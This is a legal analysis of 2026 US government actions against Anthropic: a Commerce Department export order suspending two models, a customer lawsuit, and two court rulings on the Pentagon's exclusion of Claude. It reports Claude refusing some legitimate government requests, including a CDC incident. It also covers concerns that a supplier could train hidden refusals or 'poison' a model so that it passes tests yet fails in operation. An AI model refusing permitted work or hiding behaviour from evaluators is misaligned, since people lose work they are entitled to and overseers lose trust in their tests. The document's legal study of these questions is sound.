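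Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on June 12. HSF Kramer reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic needed a licence before it gave either model to any foreign person anywhere, and it faced civil and criminal penalties if it disobeyed. Lutnick did not explain why the restriction was necessary. Bloomberg obtained a copy of the letter, and News Times reprinted its story as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

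Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that night. Britain's AI Security Institute was among the users that lost access, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The institute had been testing the models, so the order also interrupted the work of a public body outside the US government that could have checked whether the department's fears were justified.

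### How the order ended

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on June 15, and talks continued daily. On June 26 Lutnick wrote again to say that safeguards were now good enough for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the exemption covered more than 100 US companies and government agencies. It also covered the foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time.

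Fable 5 was unavailable to everyone from June 12 until July 1. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the June 26 letter in which Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for Mythos 5 only and left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. Anthropic wrote on June 30 that it had suspended both models for all users and that Fable 5 would return the next day. TechSpot's *A legal tech startup is suing the US government* contradicts both statements, describing Anthropic restoring Fable 5 with nationality checks while the order was still in force. The confusion may have arisen because Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the shutdown to allow it to collect data on users' nationality.

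The government withdrew the order on June 30, after the Commerce Department's testing centre tested Anthropic's new filter. Anthropic also announced commitments to the government, including earlier access to its most capable future models, computing power for official testing and prompt warning of serious jailbreaks. In his letter of June 26, Lutnick mentioned a promise to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". If the department made such promises a condition of lifting the order, a reviewer might ask whether it had used its power over exports for another purpose.

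### Whether export law fitted

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of technology that has both civilian and military uses. Its powers come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and its detailed rules are the Export Administration Regulations. BIS normally publishes a list of the items that need a licence, but it can also write privately to one company to require a licence for particular exports. This "is informed" letter takes effect at once and requires no public consultation.

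BIS has often used these letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says the tool is not new but calls the breadth of the June order unprecedented. Earlier letters usually dealt with sales to specific customers, while this one covered every foreign national in the world.

Lutnick cited two provisions. One was section 744.22 of the regulations (BIS, *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*). It lets BIS require a licence when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach, or be used for, the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Yet Lutnick's letter applied to all countries and all uses, so even a Canadian programmer needed a licence. BIS also reviews applications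 under this section with a "presumption of denial", so the programmer could expect to be refused.

The department could have defended a blanket ban as a precaution because Anthropic had no reliable way to tell a programmer from a spy. Rozenshtein points out that this defence depends on whether Fable 5's safeguards were inadequate, which the two sides disputed. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), accepts that public reports gave some support to the finding of risk, but it knows of no precedent for using such a finding to restrict every foreigner.

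The other provision was section 4817 of the export statute, which FindLaw reproduces. It requires the Commerce Secretary to control "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security, and it expressly allows interim controls "by informing a person that a license is required", which describes the June letter well. But several agencies must first identify the technology together, in a process that weighs the effect of controls on American developers and lets the public comment. Read naturally, the section requires this even for interim controls.

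On June 18, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether the department had followed the process and, if not, what entitled it to skip the process (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"*, 2026).

A more basic objection is that using a model over the internet may not be an export. Under the regulations, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. But Fable 5's users receive its answers and never see its weights, the numbers that make it work. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software in the cloud was not an export if the provider handed over no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls,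 which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the department's possible reply that access might give away the technology after all, because a foreign company can put a huge number of questions to a model and use the answers to train a rival, a practice called distillation. The essay counters that BIS does not treat giving a foreigner a compiled program as a release of technology, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein suggests another theory, that an individual answer could be controlled technology if it contained information needed to build something such as a cyberattack tool. However, Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves and did not identify any such answers.

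Rozenshtein called the department's legal authority plausible on June 15, a day before Bloomberg published the letter. The letter's text made the order harder to defend because the ban was worldwide, while the rule concerns certain countries. A judge could see that mismatch by reading the two documents, but would need technical evidence to decide whether distillation amounts to an export.

### What the export statute leaves to the courts

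Section 4821 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts functions under the export statute from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, with two listed exceptions. The exemption covers the duty to consult the public on new rules, formal hearing procedures and the whole chapter on judicial review, including the arbitrary-and-capricious standard. Without it, the objections above would have had a fair chance. Under *Loper Bright*, a court would have decided for itself what "export" means, and under *State Farm* it would have expected the department to explain why a narrower order was not enough.

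The exemption does not cover the Freedom of Information Act, so anyone may still request the department's records. But the Act lets agencies withhold classified documents, and the evidence behind a national security order is likely to be classified.

Courts can probably still hear constitutional claims against the order. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a statute does not bar constitutional claims unless Congress has made that intention clear. A Lawfare article applies this rule to the law behind the Pentagon's separate dispute with Anthropic. The rule should also apply to section 4821, which exempts export controls from parts of one statute and does not mention the Constitution.

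Anthropic might have argued that the government denied it due process by giving no reasons and almost no time to respond, and that officials were punishing it for its public positions on military uses of AI. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to break with the company. A judge hearing a retaliation claim could have examined the department's motives, and therefore whether it really believed its own safety case. But the claim was Anthropic's to bring, and the company chose to negotiate instead.

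### Leedom v. Kyne and NRC v. Texas

A challenger can also bring an ultra vires claim, which needs no statute to authorise it. Before Congress passed the APA in 1946, people harmed by an unlawful official act often had no statute to sue under, but judges sometimes used their general power to grant injunctions. The leading modern case is *Leedom v. Kyne* (1958). The National Labor Relations Board had put professional and other employees into a single bargaining unit without letting the professionals vote on it, which the statute forbade. Congress had provided no way to challenge that kind of order directly, but the Supreme Court allowed the suit because the board had tried to use a power that Congress had "specifically withheld".

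In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission et al. v. Texas et al* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court restated how narrow this route is. The NRC had licensed a company to store spent nuclear fuel in West Texas. The state of Texas sued, as did Fasken, a local business that grazes cattle and runs oil and gas wells. They argued that the law did not allow private storage away from a reactor, and the Fifth Circuit cancelled the licence.

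The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three without deciding whether the licence was lawful. The statute governing challenges to NRC licences lets a "party aggrieved" sue, whereas the APA lets any "person" aggrieved do so. Justice Kavanaugh relied on that wording to hold that opponents whom the NRC had not admitted to its hearing could not sue. Texas had only submitted comments. Fasken had asked to join the hearing, but the NRC refused, and Fasken lost a separate court case over the refusal.

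Texas and Fasken replied that they did not need to be parties, because the NRC had acted entirely outside its powers. Kavanaugh feared that such claims would become an easy way round every limit that Congress puts on lawsuits. He allowed them only under strict conditions:

- The agency must have gone entirely beyond its powers and broken a specific prohibition in a statute. A mistaken reading of the law is not enough.
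- The challenger must have had no adequate chance of review by another route.
- Congress must not have set up a review scheme that rules out every other kind of judicial review.

Quoting an earlier appeals court ruling, he called such a claim "essentially a Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football that rarely succeeds. Texas and Fasken failed the first condition because they were making an ordinary argument about what a statute meant. They failed the second because they could have asked to join the hearing and gone to court if refused, as Fasken did. Even the three dissenters, who thought the licence unlawful, did not adopt the ultra vires argument.

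For export controls, the last condition is the most uncertain. The government could argue that section 4821 shows Congress wanted no judicial review at all. A challenger could answer that the section only makes parts of the APA inapplicable, without replacing them with another system of review, and that ultra vires claims are older than the APA. The wording of section 4821 favours the challenger, though a judge might hesitate to let a customer use an exceptional remedy to stop a national security order.

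### Legion's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, the customer that did go to court, is a San Jose, California, company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. Its Canadian developers work from Canada. On June 23 Legion sued the government in federal court in Washington, asking the court to set aside the order. It also planned to seek a preliminary injunction, which would have put the order on hold while the case continued. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and argued that a company that falls behind in AI during a suspension cannot catch up later.

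Legion claimed that the order went beyond what the export statute and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the main US sanctions law, allow. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports that Legion also argued that no existing export classification covers access to a model in the cloud. Both arguments are serious, but after NRC v. Texas they look like ordinary arguments about how far a statute reaches, which are not enough for an ultra vires claim.

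Another of Legion's arguments came closer to what the Supreme Court requires. The sanctions law protects the free flow of "informational materials", such as publications and films, and Legion argued that Fable 5 qualified. Section 4817 provides that the Commerce Secretary "may not control under this subsection" the export of any technology that the sanctions law protects in this way. This specific prohibition is in the same subsection that Lutnick had cited. Legion would still have had to persuade a judge that an AI model is informational material. The government could have answered that the prohibition limits only section 4817, and that the order also rested on section 744.22.

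Legion's standing to sue looked fairly strong. A claimant in federal court must normally show a real injury that the defendant caused and that a ruling could remedy. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the company's claim to a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5, and the order applied directly to Legion's Canadian developers. The rule about parties in NRC v. Texas would not have blocked the suit, because that rule comes from the nuclear statutes and the Commerce Department held no hearing that Legion could have joined.

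The injury to Legion's American staff was less direct. The order did not forbid them to use the model, but they lost access because Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality. Anthropic was not a party to the case, so a judge could not have made it switch Fable 5 back on. However, Anthropic had announced that it wanted to do so, and the order was the obvious obstacle.

The government withdrew the order a week after Legion sued. Courts usually dismiss a case as moot once there is nothing left to remedy, but a defendant can't always escape a ruling by stopping what it was doing. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), officials had taken a man off the government's No Fly List, but the Supreme Court let his challenge continue because the government had not shown that it would not put him back on. Legion could have pointed to Lutnick's letter of June 26, in which he reserved the right to adjust the licence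 requirements if circumstances changed. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* reports that Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, said he was suing partly because the government could restrict another company in the same way.

Legion voluntarily dropped its claims, according to *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, July 7, 2026). The case lasted about two weeks and ended with no reported ruling on standing, mootness or the legality of the order. Legion had regained access to the model, and a small company has little reason to pay for more litigation just to set a precedent. The Commerce Department can therefore send another such letter without a court having ruled on whether the first was lawful.

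### Approval by request

OpenAI released its model GPT-5.6 on June 26 to a short list of government-approved partners. The administration had reportedly asked it to stagger the release while officials looked into security concerns. Mayer Brown, which does not name the company, quotes the developer's announcement as calling this a "short-term step" that offered the best path to wider availability in the following weeks. According to Axios, OpenAI also said that such government reviews were not sustainable.

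This approval is harder to challenge than the order against Anthropic. Lutnick's letter had a date, a signature and a list of legal provisions. With GPT-5.6, the government seems to have made a request, and a court can't set aside a request that the company was free to refuse. In practice, OpenAI may not have been free to refuse, since a competitor had lost its newest models overnight two weeks earlier. HSF Kramer doubts that pre-release review is truly voluntary when the government can impose export controls on a developer at the last minute.

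People outside the two companies had even fewer ways to challenge the government's decisions. A hospital or bank that wanted Mythos 5 but was not on the June 26 list had no published criteria to meet. Someone who feared that the approved partners would misuse a model had no hearing to attend and would have struggled to show that they had been personally harmed.

Executive Order 14409 required a framework that was supposed to make approvals more regular, and officials had until August 1 to produce it. By late June they had not published its procedures, standards or definitions. The benchmarking process is classified under the executive order, so a developer could learn that its model had crossed the threshold without learning where the threshold was. The executive order also states that it creates no rights enforceable against the government.

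Courts may still have more room to review decisions under the framework than under export law. Section 4821 exempts only functions under the export statute, so a developer could try to use the APA to challenge a decision by the director of the National Security Agency that a model is a "covered frontier model". The government would probably reply that the label has no legal consequences because everything that follows from it is voluntary. That argument would be weaker if officials used the label to decide which developers received an export control letter.

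### What a reviewer could examine

A judge could review parts of the June order without secret evidence. The judge could compare Lutnick's letter with the two provisions he cited, and ask whether other agencies had identified the models as an emerging technology. The measurement of the model, and the risk officials inferred from it, are much harder to check than these legal questions.

The four House members' letter is a good guide to what a fuller review would need. They asked for the technical evaluations behind the order and the names of the people who prepared them. They wanted to know whether other public models had the same capability, and whether the department measured every model against the same standard. They also asked when officials first raised their concerns with Anthropic, what the company would have to do to get the restriction lifted, and who would decide. They offered to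 receive the answers in a classified meeting, anticipating an objection about secrecy.

Judges and members of Congress can read classified papers in private, so secrecy need not prevent review. Review is harder when officials haven't written down their criteria. A judge who obtained the June file might find a test result but no rule for deciding what result was bad enough to justify the order. The judge could then say that the department had no standard, but could not say whether Fable 5's result was bad enough.

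The public evidence comes almost entirely from Anthropic. The company reported that less capable models could spot the same flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one attack demonstrated in Amazon's report. An independent tester could repeat both comparisons fairly easily, though the results would not rule out that the bypass worked on harder targets. Anthropic also reported that the Commerce Department's testers agreed that its safeguards were extremely strong. If so, the department would have to explain what changed between June 12 and June 30, since its testers had examined both the old and new safeguards.

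Anthropic has proposed a scale for grading jailbreaks and is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it needs and how easily someone could discover it. Because the companies designing the scale would also be graded on it, a regulator would have good reason to set its own cut-offs. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish a new export classification listing the technical parameters that concern it. With either in place, a reviewer could ask how officials had scored a particular jailbreak and whether the evidence supported the score.

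Section 4817 also requires the Commerce Secretary to report to several congressional committees at least every 180 days on actions taken under it. Because Lutnick cited that section, the June order should appear in one of those reports. The committees could then press him for the reasons he left out of his letter to Anthropic.

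## Two courts review the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude

No court ruled on the June export order, but two courts have ruled on an earlier US restriction on Anthropic's models. In March 2026 the Pentagon excluded Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, from its systems as a "supply chain risk". It relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge the exclusion under each in a separate court. On August 27 a federal judge in California struck down the exclusion under one statute. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington, considering nearly the same facts, upheld the exclusion under the other.

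### The dispute

The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin, recounts the government's use of Claude. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. Anthropic's terms allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. With those restrictions in place, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

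That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI can do with data about Americans. The Pentagon thought that no supplier should have a veto over lawful military operations. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on February 26.

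The next day, in a social media post, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, completed a four-page risk memo afterwards, on March 2, and Hegseth made his formal determinations on March 3. Anthropic received notice on March 4. The Pentagon's chief information officer then gave Pentagon staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

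### Two definitions of supply chain risk

Congress enacted what is now section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code because it feared that a global technology industry had left the Pentagon's systems open to attack. Eight years later it passed the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), whose relevant part is section 4713 of Title 41. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* quotes FASCSA's definition of supply chain risk, which resembles the one in section 3252 but uses some broader terms. Hickey's *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (2026) explains the special route for challenges under FASCSA.

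| | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| What the statute protects | National security systems | Information technology products that the statute covers |
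| What the secretary must find | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
| Where a supplier can sue | A federal district court, under the APA | The D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of notice |

Both courts could examine the Pentagon's reasoning under similar standards of review. Under the APA, Lin could set aside a decision that was arbitrary, violated the statute or skipped a required procedure. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic raised the same kinds of objection in its petition to the D.C. Circuit and also argued that the record did not support the decision.

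### No evidence of access to deployed models

Michael's main fear was that Anthropic would disable Claude, or change how it behaved, in the middle of a military operation. Lin found nothing in the administrative record to explain how Anthropic could do this. According to Anthropic's detailed account of its technology, which the government did not contest, Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and cannot see what users ask it. The model doesn't change by itself either. To replace it, Anthropic has to train a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it in operations.

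The government's case changed as the lawsuit went on. On March 17 Michael told the court that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk from updates. By the summer the government's lawyers were arguing that Anthropic might "poison" a future version of the model. Lin replied that the Pentagon controls when it installs a new version, and that it had offered no evidence that its tests would miss a deliberate flaw. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left the Pentagon's loss of trust in Anthropic as the only thing that set the company apart.

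Anthropic's technical account came from sworn statements by two of its executives, which were outside the administrative record. Lin could use them freely for Anthropic's constitutional claims, which are not confined to that record. For the APA claims, she used a statement by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, only as background on how the technology works, because the record did not cover that. She did not use it to judge whether the Pentagon's decision was correct or wise, and wrote that she would have reached the same conclusion without it. The government had weak grounds to object, since it had cited Ramasamy's description of the Pentagon's testing and had added two of Michael's later statements to the record.

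This seems a sensible way for a judge to learn about an AI system when officials have left basic facts out of the file. But evidence admitted as background can easily end up serving as proof. Once a judge knows that nobody at Anthropic can reach an installed model, Michael's main reason looks wrong, whatever the judge calls the evidence. Lin avoided most of that difficulty because the government had stopped defending the claim. If the government had responded with evidence from its own engineers, she would have had to choose between two technical accounts, which would be hard to describe as using the evidence only for background.

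### What "adversary" and "necessary" meant

Michael had written that Anthropic's restrictive terms gave the company an "operational veto", and that this met the definition in section 3252. Lin disagreed. She read "adversary" together with "sabotage" and "maliciously", and concluded that Congress was concerned with covert acts and hacking, neither of which describes a supplier openly insisting on contract terms.

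The government also argued that Anthropic's behaviour made future sabotage more likely. It cited the company's public criticism and an Anthropic executive who had reportedly questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Lin thought this did not follow. There was no evidence that Anthropic had tried to stop the operation, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to it. She wrote that a supplier does not become a potential adversary of the United States by asking probing questions or refusing contract terms.

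The Pentagon also had trouble showing that the exclusion was "necessary". It could have stopped using Claude under its ordinary purchasing rules, and Anthropic had offered to help with the change. The government replied that those rules would not stop Anthropic from working as a subcontractor. But Michael's memo did not mention this concern, and Lin thought the ordinary rules appeared to address it.

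The government's lawyers borrowed the language of *Baltimore Gas* to ask for the same deference to the Pentagon's predictions of supply chain risk. Lin held that the exclusion would fail even with the greatest possible deference, because the Pentagon had given no concrete reason to suspect secret sabotage. She accepted that courts owe the government deference on national security, but quoted a Supreme Court ruling that security concerns do not justify "abdication of the judicial role". Judge Leventhal had also used the word "abdication" about technical cases 50 years earlier.

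### Missing steps and doubtful reasons

Lin also found that the Pentagon had skipped steps that section 3252 and its own regulations require. Hegseth declared that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available, but no document discussed any. He had to explain to congressional committees which alternatives he had considered, but did not do so in his letters to them. The regulations also called for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote it instead, while he was still negotiating with Anthropic. The government called these errors harmless, but Lin thought Hegseth might have decided differently with fuller information.

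She then applied *State Farm* and held that the decision was arbitrary. She found the reasons implausible, contrary to the evidence, and apparently a pretext. Hegseth had announced the result on a Friday, and Michael's memo was ready the following Monday. On March 4, two days after calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security, Michael emailed the company that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin admitted the email, which was outside the record, as evidence of bad faith, though she again wrote that she did not need it.

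The same evidence helped Anthropic show that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing it for its speech. The government argued that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused its terms in private. Lin found that the government had not proved this. Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years without any recorded security concern, and Hegseth attacked the company's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his post.

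### The failed ultra vires claim

In California, Anthropic lost one of its main claims, that Trump's order to every agency was ultra vires because neither a statute nor the Constitution gave him the power to make it. Lin held that accusing a president of exceeding his authority under a statute does not automatically raise a constitutional claim. Anthropic had cited four procurement statutes only in passing, without claiming that Trump had broken any of them, and had not shown that he clearly lacked constitutional authority.

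The loss made little practical difference, because Lin had other grounds for stopping most of the agencies from carrying out Trump's order. But the loss shows how much the APA helped Anthropic. To defeat Hegseth's designation under the APA, Anthropic had to show that he had misread section 3252 or reasoned badly. If Congress had exempted section 3252 from the APA, as it exempted the export statute, Anthropic would probably have had to rely on its constitutional claims.

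Lin set the designation aside instead of leaving it in force while the Pentagon reconsidered. She did not require the Pentagon to use Claude, and the Pentagon could still choose another supplier by lawful means.

### What satisfied the D.C. Circuit

The case under FASCSA went to Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao. In April they refused to suspend the exclusion while the case was pending. The Clearinghouse reports that they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains vital AI technology during an active military conflict.

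In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Rao joined. Anthropic argued that "manipulate" should be read in light of the nearby words "sabotage" and "maliciously". But the definition uses "manipulate" twice, once for what a person does to a product and once for the effect on how the product works, and Katsas did not think the word implied bad intent in both places. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that he considered manipulation in this sense a "certainty", since Anthropic restricts Claude deliberately.

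Katsas found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that Claude was a security risk. He relied on several facts:

- Anthropic admitted that it builds restrictions into Claude to stop it from doing certain tasks.
- Claude had refused some requests from government users.
- The Pentagon and Anthropic had disagreed over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in an overseas operation. Press reports that Anthropic put in the record identified it as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro.
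- Anthropic trained the models and could offer updated versions.

MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Katsas's conclusion that the Pentagon reasonably worried a "critical defense system" using Claude might "fail to engage". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. The majority did not need that claim, because Anthropic could train a restriction into a model before delivering it.

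The refusals are limited evidence about Claude Gov, which Anthropic had adapted for national security users. The incident that the government cited in California involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude in 2025. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result. The incident does show that a model can refuse legitimate government work, which was the kind of risk Katsas had in mind.

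### How the opacity of AI models helped the government

Nobody can reliably predict everything a large AI model will do by inspecting it. At the hearing in May, two of the judges suggested that this supported the Pentagon. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Katsas as saying that "the model is still unpredictable" and Rao as calling it "a fundamental black box". If the Pentagon cannot see what a model has learned to refuse, it has to rely on the supplier, and Anthropic had said openly that it did not want the military to use Claude for certain things.

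Lin drew the opposite conclusion from the same fact. All advanced AI models are opaque, so an argument from opacity alone would justify excluding every AI supplier and could not explain why the Pentagon had singled out Anthropic. The majority's version is stronger because it adds a reason to worry about Anthropic in particular.

Even so, how reasonable the Pentagon's fear is depends on how well testing can reveal a hidden refusal. The Pentagon tests each model on prompts that imitate the work it will do. If those tests are good, the Pentagon could find most of the refusals that matter before it installs the model. If a model can pass the tests and still refuse in battle, the fear is more reasonable. Lin counted the lack of evidence on this point against the government, while under the majority's approach, uncertainty about the model counted in the government's favour.

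### Why Anthropic's motive did not matter

ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as having "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions". But the majority held that the definition of a supply chain risk depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". A weapon that fails is equally useless to a soldier whether the cause is its supplier's ethical objections or a saboteur.

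But every major AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests. On this reading, that counts as manipulating the product, so the definition leaves out hardly anyone. The main limits on the Pentagon are then that it must find an exclusion necessary and find that no less intrusive measure would do, and the majority accepted Hegseth's findings on both. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could now use FASCSA against American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. CCIA, a technology industry association that had supported Anthropic in court, called the decision "troubling" in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

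### Judge Henderson's dissent

Henderson thought the majority had read FASCSA too broadly. She wrote that a contractor would now have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat", and added, "I cannot agree that this is the scenario the Congress had in mind". In her view, Congress wanted to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not from an American company that openly builds safety limits into its products. The Clearinghouse's summary incorrectly describes her as arguing that Anthropic fell within the definition, when she wrote the opposite.

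She had taken a similar view at the hearing, where she saw no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach" (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026). *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words describe the threats it had in mind.

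The history of the two statutes supports the majority's reading. Congress had already written a definition limited to an "adversary" who might "subvert" a system. In 2018 it chose "any person" and "manipulate" instead, and judges usually assume that a change of wording has a purpose. Congress may have wanted to cover people who are not enemies, such as a careless or compromised supplier. It seems less likely that Congress also meant to cover a supplier whose restrictions the government knew about and had accepted by contract for two years.

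### Notice before or after the restriction

The two courts also disagreed about when Anthropic should have had a chance to reply. Lin held that the government violated due process by acting before Anthropic could reply. She relied on a D.C. Circuit ruling from nine days earlier in favour of Hesai, which the Pentagon had labelled a "Chinese military company". Unless the government shows a specific need for urgency, it must warn an organisation before labelling it a security risk, disclose the unclassified evidence and let it respond at least in writing.

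If the Pentagon had warned Anthropic before designating it under section 3252, the company could have corrected a basic mistake. Michael's memo relied largely on the idea that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation, and Anthropic's engineers could have explained why it couldn't. Instead, the company learned the factual basis for the designation only after it sued. The Pentagon later filed the whole record in public, so secrecy was not what prevented an earlier warning.

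Under FASCSA, Hegseth had found that an "urgent national security interest" required immediate action. The D.C. Circuit's majority held that the Pentagon had satisfied due process by promptly telling Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, and letting the company contest it. MLex reports that the Pentagon refused Anthropic's request for reconsideration in June. A chance to respond after the decision is less useful than one before it, because officials would have to reverse a position that their own secretary had publicly called "final".

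The claim of urgency was also open to doubt. Hegseth had given the military up to six months to stop using Claude, and Michael was still trying to reach a deal the day after the determination. If the Pentagon really feared sabotage, it would normally switch the model off at once. But replacing software during a war takes time, and a department might reasonably begin immediately even if it cannot finish quickly.

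### Why the rulings differ

The wording of the statutes explains much of the split. Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, because section 3252 requires an adversary and FASCSA does not. A judge could therefore agree with both courts about what "supply chain risk" means. The government had made a similar point in early September, when it argued that the two designations were "distinct agency actions" (MLex, *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation*, 2026).

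Both statutes require the secretary to find that exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Lin looked for evidence that Hegseth had considered alternatives and found only a bare statement. The D.C. Circuit rejected Anthropic's challenge to the same kind of finding under FASCSA. According to the Clearinghouse, the court held that balancing the risks of new technology was the secretary's responsibility. This difference reflects the D.C. Circuit's greater willingness to defer to the Pentagon.

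The courts also asked different technical questions. Lin wanted to know how Anthropic could secretly sabotage a system, and the government could not tell her. Katsas considered it enough that Anthropic could shape what Claude would do, which nobody disputed. The government's concession about deployed models therefore badly hurt its case in California but hardly affected it in Washington.

Lin and the majority also saw the government's motives differently. The majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic because it refused an essential contract term, not because of its views on AI policy. Both courts applied the First Amendment, but to different actions. Lin reviewed Trump's order to every agency and Hegseth's ban on all business between Anthropic and military contractors, which the government conceded had no basis in any statute. Measures that broad are hard to explain as a response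 to a contract dispute. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion of Claude from the Pentagon's own systems and contract work, which is easier to explain that way.

Before the lawsuits, Lawfare predicted that Hegseth's public statements would damage the government's case, though it accepted that the Pentagon had some legitimate worries about Anthropic's reliability as a supplier. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), who filed a brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit, thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to buy a different model but a weaker reason to label the supplier a security threat, because the label also damages its business with other customers.

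### A decision about trust

The Pentagon decided that it did not trust Anthropic as a supplier. Neither statute sets a safety threshold, so the Pentagon did not find that Claude had failed one. The government also did not claim that its audit of the Anthropic software already in use had found anything malicious. These cases are therefore little guide to how a court would review a test score or a regulator's choice of cut-off. The Pentagon was also acting partly as a customer, and a customer can reject a product for reasons that would not justify banning it for everyone.

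Some of the reasoning would still apply to a threshold decision. If a statute let a regulator ban a model that someone might "manipulate", courts would have very few limits to enforce. A narrower phrase, such as "malicious" interference, would require the regulator to prove more. A regulator is also more likely to discover a technical mistake if the developer can reply before the ban. A judge may need an outside explanation of the technology to understand the regulator's file, even if the judge cannot use that explanation to decide the case afresh.

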